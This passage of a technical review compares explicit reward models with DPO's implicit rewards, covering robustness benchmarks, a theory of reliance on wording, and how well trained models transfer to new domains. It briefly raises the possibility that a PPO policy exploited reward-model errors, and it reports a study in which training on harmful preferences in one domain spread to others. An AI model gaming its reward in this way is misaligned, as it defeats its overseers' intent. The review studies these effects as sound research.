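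Reward models can also misrank answers after changes that don't affect the correct ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and stray quotation marks. In the original mathematics problems, the result was in a box in every correct solution and under a heading in every incorrect one. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some of the more adversarial changes reduced leading models' accuracy to below chance.

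### Current benchmarks

High scores on a standard test are therefore weak evidence of robustness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench that takes about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased chatbot conversations. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. Part of this drop comes from the format, because on most questions the model must pick the one correct answer from four instead of two. A model that got each two-way comparison right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the correct answer from four only 86% of the time.

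The ranking of models also changes with the test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led RewardBench 2 with 84.1% but came last of ten models in a test by Luo, Cao and colleagues (*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, 2026). They rewrote prompts from six public benchmarks, collected answers from 20 language models, and selected the pairs on which two reward models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better, and agreed with the Skywork model on only 24.9% of its disputed pairs. One side loses each dispute, so the ten models average about 50% however good they are, and the 24.9% is not a measure of the Skywork model's overall accuracy. The result also depends on a single judge. It still shows that a model can lead a benchmark and make large errors on answers that other reward models rank correctly.

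For reinforcement learning, the match between the reward model and the policy can matter more than the reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 explicit reward models. When the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy and was trained on similar prompts, the policy generally did about as well as a DPO model trained on the same preferences, even though these reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. When the reward model came from a different line or was trained on different prompts, the policy did much worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models.

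A reward model may also give too little weight to the prompt. LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts reduced their model's accuracy less than they expected, which suggests that its scores depended mostly on the summary. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark on which a reward can't do well by scoring the answer alone. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a separate prompt to suit each answer. For example, the terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while the casual one suits a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each answer is correct for one prompt and incorrect for the other three, so a reward that ignored the prompt would rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly.

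The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested scored 70.0%. Among the Tülu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, the explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.7%. The implicit reward of the DPO model of the same size scored 55.4%, not far above what a reward that ignores the prompt would score. This difference of about 7 points is as large as the biggest that Lin and colleagues found, but Zhou and Li tested released models and did not control how each had been trained.

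## Reliance on particular words as a cause

The gap that Lin and colleagues measured is surprising, because the two kinds of reward can share a starting model, training pairs and a loss, and differ only in how they turn the network's internal state into a score. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Razin and colleagues argue that this difference largely accounts for the gap. Their argument has four premises:

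1. An explicit reward model scores an answer from one internal representation of the whole text. A training pair changes the scores of other answers according to how similar their representations are.
2. These representations largely capture meaning, so what the model learns about one answer carries over to others that mean the same.
3. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's individual tokens. The effect of a training pair therefore also depends on which tokens the other answers contain.
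4. Two answers can mean the same and share few tokens.

If these premises hold, the implicit reward should do worse than the explicit one when the wording changes, but not necessarily when the subject changes. The argument is therefore narrower than a general claim that explicit models are better.

### How one training step changes other rewards

Most of a language model is a network that turns a text into a hidden representation, which is a long list of numbers. The final layer, called the unembedding matrix, stores a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's raw score is the dot product of its list and the text's list, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The score is large when the lists are similar. The model then converts the raw scores into probabilities for the next token.

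An explicit reward model has a single list, u, in place of the matrix. Its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the representation of the prompt and answer together. An implicit reward needs the whole matrix, and needs it at every token of the answer.

Razin and colleagues take one gradient step on a training pair and work out how it changes the reward of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′. To keep the formulas readable, they hold the representations fixed and train only the final layer. For the explicit model,

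change in r(x′, y′) = η · w · ( h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected) ] ).

Here η is the learning rate, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model learns to rank the training pair correctly. The new answer gains reward if its representation is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. The formula has no term for tokens, so an answer in completely different words can gain as much as a near copy.

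For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

η · w · β² · [ S(chosen) − S(rejected) ],

where S(y) is the sum, over every token i of the new answer and every token j of the training answer y, of c(i, j) · (h_i · h_j).

The representations h_i and h_j describe the text that comes before each token, so similarity still matters. But every similarity now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

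c(i, j) = [1 if i and j are the same token, otherwise 0] − p_j(i) − p_i(j) + overlap.

The term p_j(i) is the probability of token i at j's position, and p_i(j) is the probability of token j at i's position. The overlap is the product of each vocabulary token's probabilities at the two positions, summed over the whole vocabulary. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are identical. When they differ, it can be negative, and it tends to be if each token would have been likely in the other's position, as synonyms often are.

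Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 20%, and "no" and "never" 10% each, with the rest spread over many other words. A training pair marks "yes" as chosen and "no" as rejected. The training step raises the raw score of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. Because probabilities must add up to one and "yes" began as more probable than "no", every word except "yes" loses probability. In units of a common factor, the implicit reward changes by +0.6 for "yes", −1.4 for "no", and −0.4 for both "sure" and "never". So "sure", a synonym of the chosen answer, loses exactly as much reward as "never", a synonym of the rejected one.

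A single training step that favours "yes" over "no" can teach an explicit reward model to rank "sure" above "never", a pair it has never trained on. If the representation of "sure" has a similarity of 0.9 to that of "yes" and 0.3 to that of "no", its reward rises by 0.6 units. If the similarities for "never" are reversed, its reward falls by 0.6 units.

### One-token answers that never occur in training

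Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. They assume that the representations stay fixed, that both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. They also assume that every training and test answer is a single token, and that no test answer occurs as an answer in training.

Under these assumptions, both rewards reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at 0.5 throughout training. Training never changes the raw score of an unseen token, so the implicit rewards of any two unseen tokens change by the same amount and remain tied. A tie counts as half a correct answer. The test accuracy therefore stays at 0.5 however well the representations capture meaning.

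Training the explicit model turns u towards the direction that separates the chosen training answers from the rejected ones by the widest margin. The model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly, which may be anywhere from few of them to all of them, depending on how well the representations are organised.

The one-token assumption matters a great deal because real answers often run to hundreds of tokens, most of which also occur somewhere in the training answers. Few real answers are therefore new in the theorem's sense. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li, under similar conditions, that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same.

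The theory also becomes harder to interpret when the whole network trains, because the formulas gain terms that depend on the network's architecture. Razin and colleagues address both simplifications by training every parameter and using answers of more than one token in all their experiments.

### Rewording a few short answers

The first test uses prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen answers that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Starting from four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts and kept another 40 for testing.

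With the original answers, the explicit and implicit rewards both ranked every pair correctly, even on the new prompts. When Razin and colleagues replaced the answers with paraphrases, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones. Changing the learning rate and β made no material difference.

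The researchers also checked the theorem's condition for explicit models. They took the language models before any reward training and found the widest-margin direction from the training answers. This direction ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the base models. The representations already separated agreement from disagreement, and the explicit models only had to use this separation.

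An accuracy of 0.02 means that the implicit reward put almost every reworded pair in the wrong order, which is much worse than the 0.5 in the theorem. The general formula allows this when a reworded chosen answer competes for probability more with the original chosen answers than with the rejected ones. The choice of paraphrases may also have contributed. Two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", so training makes "My" a less probable opening, and all the reworded chosen answers begin with "My response would be". The reworded rejected answers begin with "I", which opens none of the training answers. A reward based on particular words would tend to reverse these pairs for that reason alone. That is still reliance on wording, but different paraphrases might have brought the accuracy closer to 0.5.

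### Six models on chat and mathematics

The larger experiment used ordinary preference data and six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the chat setting, Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In the mathematics setting, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions. Each test set had 200 pairs.

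The token-level shifts in the chat setting are the GPT-4.1 paraphrases mentioned earlier and translations into French and Spanish. For the paraphrases, GPT-4.1 was instructed to keep the meaning of the original but reuse as few of its words as possible. The researchers judged 39 of the 40 paraphrases they read to be valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the full 400 as doubtful.

The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six models and three random seeds.

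| Training data | Test data | Kind of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, reworded | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
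| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | Token-level | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, reworded | Domain | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, French | Domain | 48.4 | 47.5 |
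| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, Spanish | Domain | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models averaged 66.5% accuracy under token-level shift, and the implicit rewards averaged 60.2%. On the reworded answers, the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 combinations of model and seed. Under domain shift, the implicit rewards were more accurate, averaging 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit models.

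This pattern fits the argument's prediction, but the chat results support it less directly than the averages suggest. The explicit models were already 10.6 points ahead before any shift. Rewording then lowered the scores by almost the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit rewards. The implicit rewards lost a larger share of their advantage over chance, 46% against 26%. Translation into French had the opposite effect, removing 42% of the explicit models' advantage and only 21% of the implicit rewards'.

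Razin and colleagues explain the gap on familiar data by treating the held-out answers as a mild token-level shift, because they are similar to the training answers but use different words. This is reasonable, although by that standard almost any test on new answers would be a test of wording. The results on translations are harder to explain, because translation replaces nearly every token. A reward that depended on familiar tokens should be less accurate on translations than on paraphrases. Translation preserves an answer's layout, names, numbers and approximate length, so the implicit reward may have relied on some of these as well as on words.

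The effect is much larger in the mathematics setting. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly, but on RewardBench's mathematics problems the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%, close to guessing. This is the strongest evidence for the argument in realistic data, because the two had about the same accuracy on the held-out pairs.

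However, it depends on a test set where formatting alone separates the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, as Wu and colleagues found. The explicit models may therefore have reached 98.8% partly by recognising a style of solution. The implicit rewards' largest lead, 22 points after training on chat, was on the same test set. Both results would be more informative on solutions with uniform formatting.

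The domain-shift averages also need careful reading. In the chat setting, the implicit rewards' lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics and code, and the two kinds of reward tied on RewardMATH. In the mathematics setting, their averages are close, at 50.5% and 51.7%, mainly because neither did better than chance on chat. The implicit reward had a consistent advantage only on code, which it ranked better after both kinds of training. The theory removes the reason to expect the implicit reward to do worse, but it doesn't explain why it did better, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

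In the experiment, the explicit reward also separated the two answers in familiar UltraFeedback pairs more widely, by an average of 1.01 standard deviations of its scores, compared with 0.81 for the implicit reward. Accuracy doesn't measure this gap. Razin and colleagues cite their earlier proof that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a reward barely distinguishes between answers. A wider gap is therefore useful in a reward model used to train a policy, provided that the model ranks the answers correctly.

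### Other possible explanations

A DPO model both scores answers and writes them, and several researchers had suggested that this makes its implicit reward harder to learn. In many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a DPO model had to learn to produce correct answers before it could recognise them, it would do worse on such tasks than an explicit reward model.

Razin and colleagues tested this with the Hamiltonian cycle task described earlier. They trained a DPO model and an explicit reward model on the same 1,000 graphs, which had ten points each. On 200 new graphs, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs of routes correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% correctly. Yet the DPO model wrote no valid cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on. In a graph with only one valid cycle, a random ordering of the ten points would succeed about once in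 181,000 attempts.

The experiment and the earlier proof show that a model can learn to check answers without learning to write them. These results concern only the ranking of answers, and they don't rule out that the double role does some harm in other tasks. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing correct answers may still explain differences between policies trained by DPO and by reward-model RLHF.

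Another possible cause is that an implicit reward depends on the representations at every token of an answer, including earlier tokens where the meaning may still be incomplete. An explicit model uses only the final representation. To test whether this difference matters, Razin and colleagues built an explicit model that scored answers using the average representation across all their tokens. It behaved much like the standard explicit model. They note that unfinished text could still matter where the last token reverses the meaning of an answer.

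The reference model is another possible cause of the gap, because the implicit reward subtracts its log-probability and the explicit reward has no such term. Razin and colleagues trained a version that used only the model's own log-probability, and the gap remained. They ran this test and the previous one on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback. Neither test removes another difference between the rewards. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with an answer's length.

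A third kind of reward model supports the argument about words more directly. A language model is given the prompt and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct, and the probability of the token "Yes" is used as the reward. Like an implicit reward, this depends on a language model's token probabilities, but not on those of the answer's own tokens. According to the theory, it should therefore behave like an explicit model.

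It mostly did. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4% on familiar data, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. The two scores under shift were close to the explicit model's, but the score on familiar data was not. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics problems, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. The comparison is imperfect because this model was trained with a different loss.

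### Two disagreements with the 2024 results

Lin and colleagues found the two rewards about equally accurate on familiar data, whereas Razin and colleagues found the explicit one more than 10 points ahead on UltraFeedback. Yong Lin is an author of both studies, but Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues. On that dataset, Lin and colleagues' explicit models also led for both Gemma models, though by less than 3 points, and tied for Mistral-7B. Both studies therefore found the explicit reward generally ahead on UltraFeedback, and they differ mainly on the size of its lead.

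The amount of data is a plausible reason for the difference. With more training pairs, a larger share of the phrases in held-out answers will have appeared in training, so the token-level shift is smaller. The training settings also differed, since Razin and colleagues used a smaller β, 0.01, and the same learning rate for both methods. But the settings are a less likely explanation, because they varied them for their largest model and saw the same pattern each time. Neither study varied the amount of data while holding everything else fixed.

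More data would not reconcile every result. If held-out answers always involve a token-level shift, the explicit model should be at least slightly more accurate on any familiar dataset. Yet in the 2024 study, the implicit reward of Gemma-7B was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit model on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. Either reliance on particular words must have mattered little there, or something else outweighed it.

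The results under domain shift differ more sharply. Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the same dataset and found that the explicit model did better, by 83.0% to 71.7%, on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code.

Most of this disagreement comes from the explicit models. In the results of Razin and colleagues, the average over mathematics and code is 78.4% for the implicit reward, 7 points above its 2024 figure, and 63.4% for the explicit model, 20 points below its own. An explicit model may need many pairs before its judgements extend from chat to reasoning, while an implicit reward may get most of its reasoning ability from a few.

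The other 2024 results fit this idea. After training on Chatbot Arena, the smallest of the three datasets with about 22,000 pairs, the implicit reward was ahead on reasoning by 73.6% to 62.0%. After training on HH-RLHF, with about 115,000 pairs, the explicit model was ahead by 70.3% to 65.0%. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so this is only suggestive. But the implicit reward's advantage under domain shift may be confined to small training sets, so developers can't assume that it holds at the scale of ordinary preference data.

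### Evidence from 2026

Later work is relevant to the argument but does not repeat the controlled comparison. On Zhou and Li's benchmark, the explicit Tülu 3 reward model beat its DPO counterpart by about 7 points overall and led in all four subject areas, including reasoning, where it scored 59.2% against 54.1%. When the task was to pick the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit model succeeded 39.3% of the time and the DPO model's implicit reward 31.1%.

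These results are compatible with reliance on particular words, because a reward that depended mainly on an answer's wording and hardly on the prompt would score close to chance on this benchmark. But a reward could also depend little on the prompt for reasons unrelated to particular words.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tests several variants of DPO on UltraFeedback and on two datasets that the models had not trained on, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. Two variants lost more accuracy than the rest. One adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers, and the other, DPOP, penalises the model when a chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. Both additions tie the model more closely to the exact text of the chosen answers, so the larger loss is consistent with Razin and colleagues' argument. However, the paper compares only implicit rewards,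 so the result can't show whether wording accounts for the difference between implicit and explicit rewards.

Some researchers who use implicit rewards to score the steps of an unfinished answer have proposed other reasons for poor generalisation. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that such token-by-token rewards fit their training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. It attributes this to noise, because training has to divide the credit for one final outcome among many tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points to a mismatch, since training fits a single total for the whole answer but the reward is then used to score the answer's beginning. This mismatch doesn't arise when a reward ranks complete answers, as in the experiments above, but the noise might, since a preference label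 also gives only one verdict on a whole answer.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues on explicit reward models suggests a more direct test. They paraphrased each training answer and added a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The models became more robust to paraphrases and to other kinds of change they had not been trained on. Explicit models therefore also rely on wording to some extent, and training can reduce this. The same penalty could be added to DPO. If reliance on words is the main cause of the gap, a DPO model trained with it should recover most of the lost accuracy. If it did not, one of the other explanations would become more likely.

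## How the trained models behave outside their training domain

Ranking tests measure how well a reward ranks answers, but users see only the answers the trained model writes. To compare DPO with reward-model RLHF on written answers, researchers train a model with each method, give both models prompts from a new domain and have a judge compare their answers.

### Early tests on news articles

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They compared supervised fine-tuning, PPO against a reward model, and best-of-16 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. PPO beat supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of text and best-of-16 beat PPO, but performance dropped by about the same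 amount on news for all three.

The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6% on news summaries, which raters also agree about less. Kirk and colleagues concluded that best-of-16's score dropped because of the model that wrote the summaries, not the reward model that chose between them. In a separate test on instructions with several dependent steps, PPO's score fell much less than fine-tuning's. The study did not include DPO.

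Rafailov and colleagues had already compared DPO with PPO on the same shift from Reddit to news. When each model always chose its most probable next token, DPO's summaries beat the human-written news summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's did in 26%. With slightly more random sampling, the win rates were 31% for DPO and 23% for PPO. On Reddit posts, their win rates had differed by only about four points.

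### Five methods and three shifts

In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues ran a broader comparison on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, starting from versions without post-training. They compared PPO and GRPO policies, trained against explicit reward models, with DPO and two related direct methods, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. ORPO combines fine-tuning on the chosen answers with a term that favours them over the rejected ones, and needs no reference model.

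The researchers took preference labels from a source domain and tested each model both there and in a target domain. They studied three shifts:

- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles
- from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to questions on one for cooks
- from harmful requests about cybercrime to harmful requests about violence and physical harm.

For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with a human-written one from the dataset. For harmful requests, the score was the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

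They also varied the supervised fine-tuning that came before preference training. The table shows the Llama model's win rates in per cent, first on summaries of Reddit posts and then on summaries of news articles. The column headings give the fine-tuning data. The preference labels come from Reddit except in the last column, where a larger model's summaries of news articles replace the original data in both fine-tuning and preference training.

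| Method | No fine-tuning | Reddit | Reddit and news | News | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 45.0 / 16.0 | 59.6 / 36.1 | 61.6 / 57.3 | 66.2 / 54.9 | 95.7 / 83.4 |
| DPO | 89.9 / 58.1 | 85.2 / 38.3 | 87.7 / 68.5 | 67.8 / 56.8 | 95.8 / 78.5 |
| KTO | 79.0 / 41.0 | 81.1 / 51.1 | 60.9 / 55.4 | 65.1 / 56.4 | 95.4 / 83.0 |
| ORPO | 64.2 / 47.6 | 61.0 / 35.3 | 60.8 / 57.0 | 65.0 / 57.1 | 96.8 / 82.4 |
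| PPO | – | 44.3 / 59.7 | 62.5 / 58.1 | 45.1 / 60.1 | 71.9 / 61.4 |
| GRPO | – | 62.6 / 58.8 | 67.9 / 60.7 | 60.1 / 63.1 | 87.2 / 80.2 |

### Whether online methods generalise better

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the direct methods generalise less well than the online ones, PPO and GRPO. Their main evidence is that DPO's win rate was 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, while GRPO's was only 3.8 points lower.

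That comparison depends on how two rows of the results are labelled, and the paper's text and table disagree. In the text, the DPO model with the 31.8-point gap (89.9% against 58.1%) is "source" DPO, which means fine-tuning on Reddit followed by preference training on Reddit. In the table, the same figures belong to DPO without any fine-tuning. If the text is right, standard DPO did about as well as PPO and GRPO on news and far better on Reddit. If the table is right, standard DPO won only 38.3% on news, about 20 points less than either online method. The table is more likely to be correct, because the same passage of the text is inconsistent about which rows it uses, taking ORPO's gap from a row with fine-tuning and KTO's from a row without it.

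Going by the table's labels, the online methods, PPO and GRPO, have an advantage in this setting, both in their news scores and in the gap between domains. Fine-tuning on Reddit alone gave a win rate of 36.1% on news. Adding DPO raised it by 2 points, whereas PPO and GRPO each raised it by about 23.

The gap between PPO's Reddit and news scores looks favourable partly because PPO did badly on Reddit. Its summaries beat the human-written ones 44.3% of the time there, about 15 percentage points less than the fine-tuned model it started from, even though its reward model was trained on Reddit preferences. PPO may have been poorly tuned, since all the methods shared one optimisation setup, or it may have exploited errors in the reward model. Its higher score on news doesn't mean that it summarised news better than Reddit posts, because its summaries were compared with different human-written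 ones in each case.

Online methods lost their advantage when the fine-tuning data also included news articles with summaries, but no preference labels for them. After fine-tuning on both Reddit and news, DPO had a 68.5% win rate on news, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 58.1% for PPO, and it also had the highest score on Reddit. Training with DPO on Reddit preferences added 11 points to the news score, while none of the other four methods added more than about 3. Preferences learned from Reddit therefore carried over to news once the model had been fine-tuned on news summaries.

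The results for OLMo don't support a general advantage for online methods either. After fine-tuning on Reddit, the win rates on news were 40.1% for DPO, 41.7% for PPO and 42.8% for GRPO, all close to the untrained model's 39.1%. ORPO, a direct method, did best with 54.0%. After mixed fine-tuning, DPO reached 66.9%, compared with 55.9% for GRPO and 42.9% for PPO.

In the safety test on OLMo, again after mixed fine-tuning, KTO raised the score from 35.9% to 70.9% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 65.0% on violence. GRPO raised the cybercrime score to 45.0% but lowered the violence score to 42.5%, making the model slightly less safe in the new domain. PPO scored 36.6% and 49.5%, barely different from the untrained model, which already had almost the same 13-point gap between violence and cybercrime.

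Training on engineering questions did not clearly improve the Llama model's answers to cooking questions. The untrained model had a win rate of 54.6% on engineering and 61.4% on cooking. Fine-tuning on engineering followed by DPO raised these to 64.0% and 62.0%, a gain of 9 points on engineering and less than 1 on cooking. The other four methods ended between 58% and 62% on cooking, so none of them clearly improved on the untrained model there. Karouzos and colleagues describe question answering as largely unaffected by the change of domain because the trained models' win rates were similar on both, but this comparison ignores the untrained model's higher win rate on cooking.

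The table gives a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. Some results are also hard to reconcile. For example, fine-tuning on Reddit before preference training lowered DPO's win rate on news by 20 points but raised KTO's by 10. Differences of a few points between methods may therefore be noise, and even the larger differences need to be confirmed with repeat runs.

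### Adapting a model to a new domain

The fine-tuning data used before preference training often mattered more than the choice of preference method. In summarisation, Llama models fine-tuned on news alone and then trained on Reddit preferences scored between 56.4% and 63.1% on news across all five methods. In this setting, DPO added only about 2 points in each domain.

The order of training also mattered. When Karouzos and colleagues added a round of Reddit fine-tuning between the news fine-tuning and DPO, win rates rose from 67.8% to 91.9% on Reddit and from 56.8% to 65.6% on news. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' advice to fine-tune on the chosen answers before DPO. Without DPO, fine-tuning on news and then Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that adapting to news last damaged the summarising skill the model had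 learned from Reddit.

The largest gains came from pseudo-labels, which are preference labels supplied by a model instead of people. Llama-3.3-70B wrote three answers to each target prompt. Each became the chosen answer in a pair, with the original human-written answer as the rejected one. Nobody compared the answers individually, but GPT-5-nano later judged 200 pairs from each of two target domains and preferred Llama's answer in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs.

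Pseudo-labels raised DPO's win rate on news to 78.5% and GRPO's to 80.2%. On safety, OLMo trained with KTO or GRPO reached about 96% in the target domain with pseudo-labels. PPO gained little on news, reaching 61.4%. Its Reddit score is uncertain because it is 71.9% in the table but 31.9% in an earlier version of the text.

Preference learning explains less of these gains than it first appears to. For Llama summaries, fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone reached a win rate of 83.4% on news, and none of the five preference methods improved on it. The rejected answers therefore seem to have added nothing useful. The fine-tuned model had a 95.7% win rate on Reddit, although it had trained only on news. Because the gain extends to Reddit, it must come partly from imitating a stronger model, though Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the relevance of the news data.

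The evaluation also favours this approach. Training on the pairs moves the model towards the larger model's style and away from that of the human-written summaries, and the test then measures how often a judge prefers its output to human-written summaries of the same kind. A high win rate shows that the model learned this style and applied it to new articles, but it is weaker evidence of whether news readers would prefer the result.

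With pseudo-labels for only a tenth of the 287,000 news examples, fine-tuning alone reached 83.7% and DPO 77.1%, almost the same as with all of them.

### The loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues compared 16 summaries of the same post, and also compared summaries of different posts. PPO's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's, and its summaries of different posts varied slightly less. They also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would restore variety, but it reduced both variety and performance.

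Karouzos and colleagues repeated the first measurement with news articles. They had each Llama model write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles. The score is one minus the average similarity between representations of the summaries' meaning, so a score of 0 means that all the summaries have the same meaning.

| Method | Trained on Reddit only | Trained on pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.46 | 0.07 |
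| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Among the models trained only on Reddit, PPO had the lowest variety score of all and KTO scored higher than GRPO, so the study's conclusion that online methods preserve variety doesn't hold for them. It does hold for the models trained with pseudo-labels, where both online methods kept about three times as much variety as the direct ones. GRPO did so with a win rate on news only 3 points below the best, which is probably the clearest advantage for an online method in the study.

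Some loss of variety is harmless in this task, since 16 accurate summaries of one article should agree. A more serious problem is that the DPO model trained on pseudo-labels used the same structure to summarise unrelated articles. Its summaries of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and football rules all began with "The article discusses" and went on to report what the author described, advised or argued. The DPO model trained only on Reddit wrote about the same articles in three different tones. These are three chosen examples, and the scores in the table can't show how common the shared structure is, because they compare only summaries of the same article.

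Models can do better on new prompts without giving less varied answers. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the usual reward for quality. After training on UltraFeedback, its models gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models, and GPT-4 scored them higher on MT-Bench, a set of questions outside the training data.

### What the AI judge misses

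In one of the cooking questions, a user asks why recipes put celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey, whether the vegetables stop the fat from smoking, and whether string beans would work instead. In the answer from the DPO model trained on engineering questions, the vegetables keep the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. The answer from the model with mixed fine-tuning is about stock and gravy.

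Karouzos and colleagues treat the engineering model's answer as a failure to adapt that the judge overlooks because the answer is clear and well reasoned. The judge's standard prompt covers only which answer is more helpful. They also wrote a version that explicitly covers whether an answer uses ordinary kitchen terms and avoids engineering jargon.

How much the engineering manner matters here is debatable, since the user did ask about fat and smoke. A clearer fault is that none of the five model answers that Karouzos and colleagues print mentions string beans. The human-written comment that the models had to beat doesn't mention them either, and recommends putting potatoes under the bird. Beating a comment like this is weak evidence that an answer is good, which helps explain how a model without post-training could win 61% of the time.

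The researchers checked the judge against people on 60 answers for each of the two forums. The judge agreed with individual annotators on 62% to 80% of the answers, and the annotators agreed with each other on about 69% for engineering and 77% for cooking. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. However, the annotators were not required to have expertise and answered the same question about helpfulness as the judge, so they could easily share its blind spots. The check also did not cover summaries, where the differences between methods were largest.

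### Comparisons in other settings

An image-generation test supports the claim for online methods more directly. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) trained models with DPO and GRPO on identical data with the same reward models, and gave DPO as many images per prompt as GRPO used in each group. DPO did better on prompts from the training domain and GRPO did better on others, though by at most 2.42%. This experiment controls for more differences between the methods than the study of summaries does, but image models may not behave like text models.

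Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, treat poor transfer as a weakness of both reward-model RLHF and DPO. They modify each method to optimise also for prompt mixtures that differ from the training data, and test the resulting models on two datasets not used in training.

Wider transfer is harmful when the preference is bad. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 pairs that taught it to prefer harmful answers in one domain, then measured its preferences in others. After training on medical pairs, an explicit reward model preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial pairs. A DPO model gave the harmful answer a higher length-adjusted probability in 70% of legal pairs and 43% of financial pairs. The reward model also preferred the harmful answer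 more often in most other domains, but on relationships the DPO model did so more often, at 79% against 55%. These figures measure ranking, so they don't show how often either approach would produce a model that writes harmful answers.

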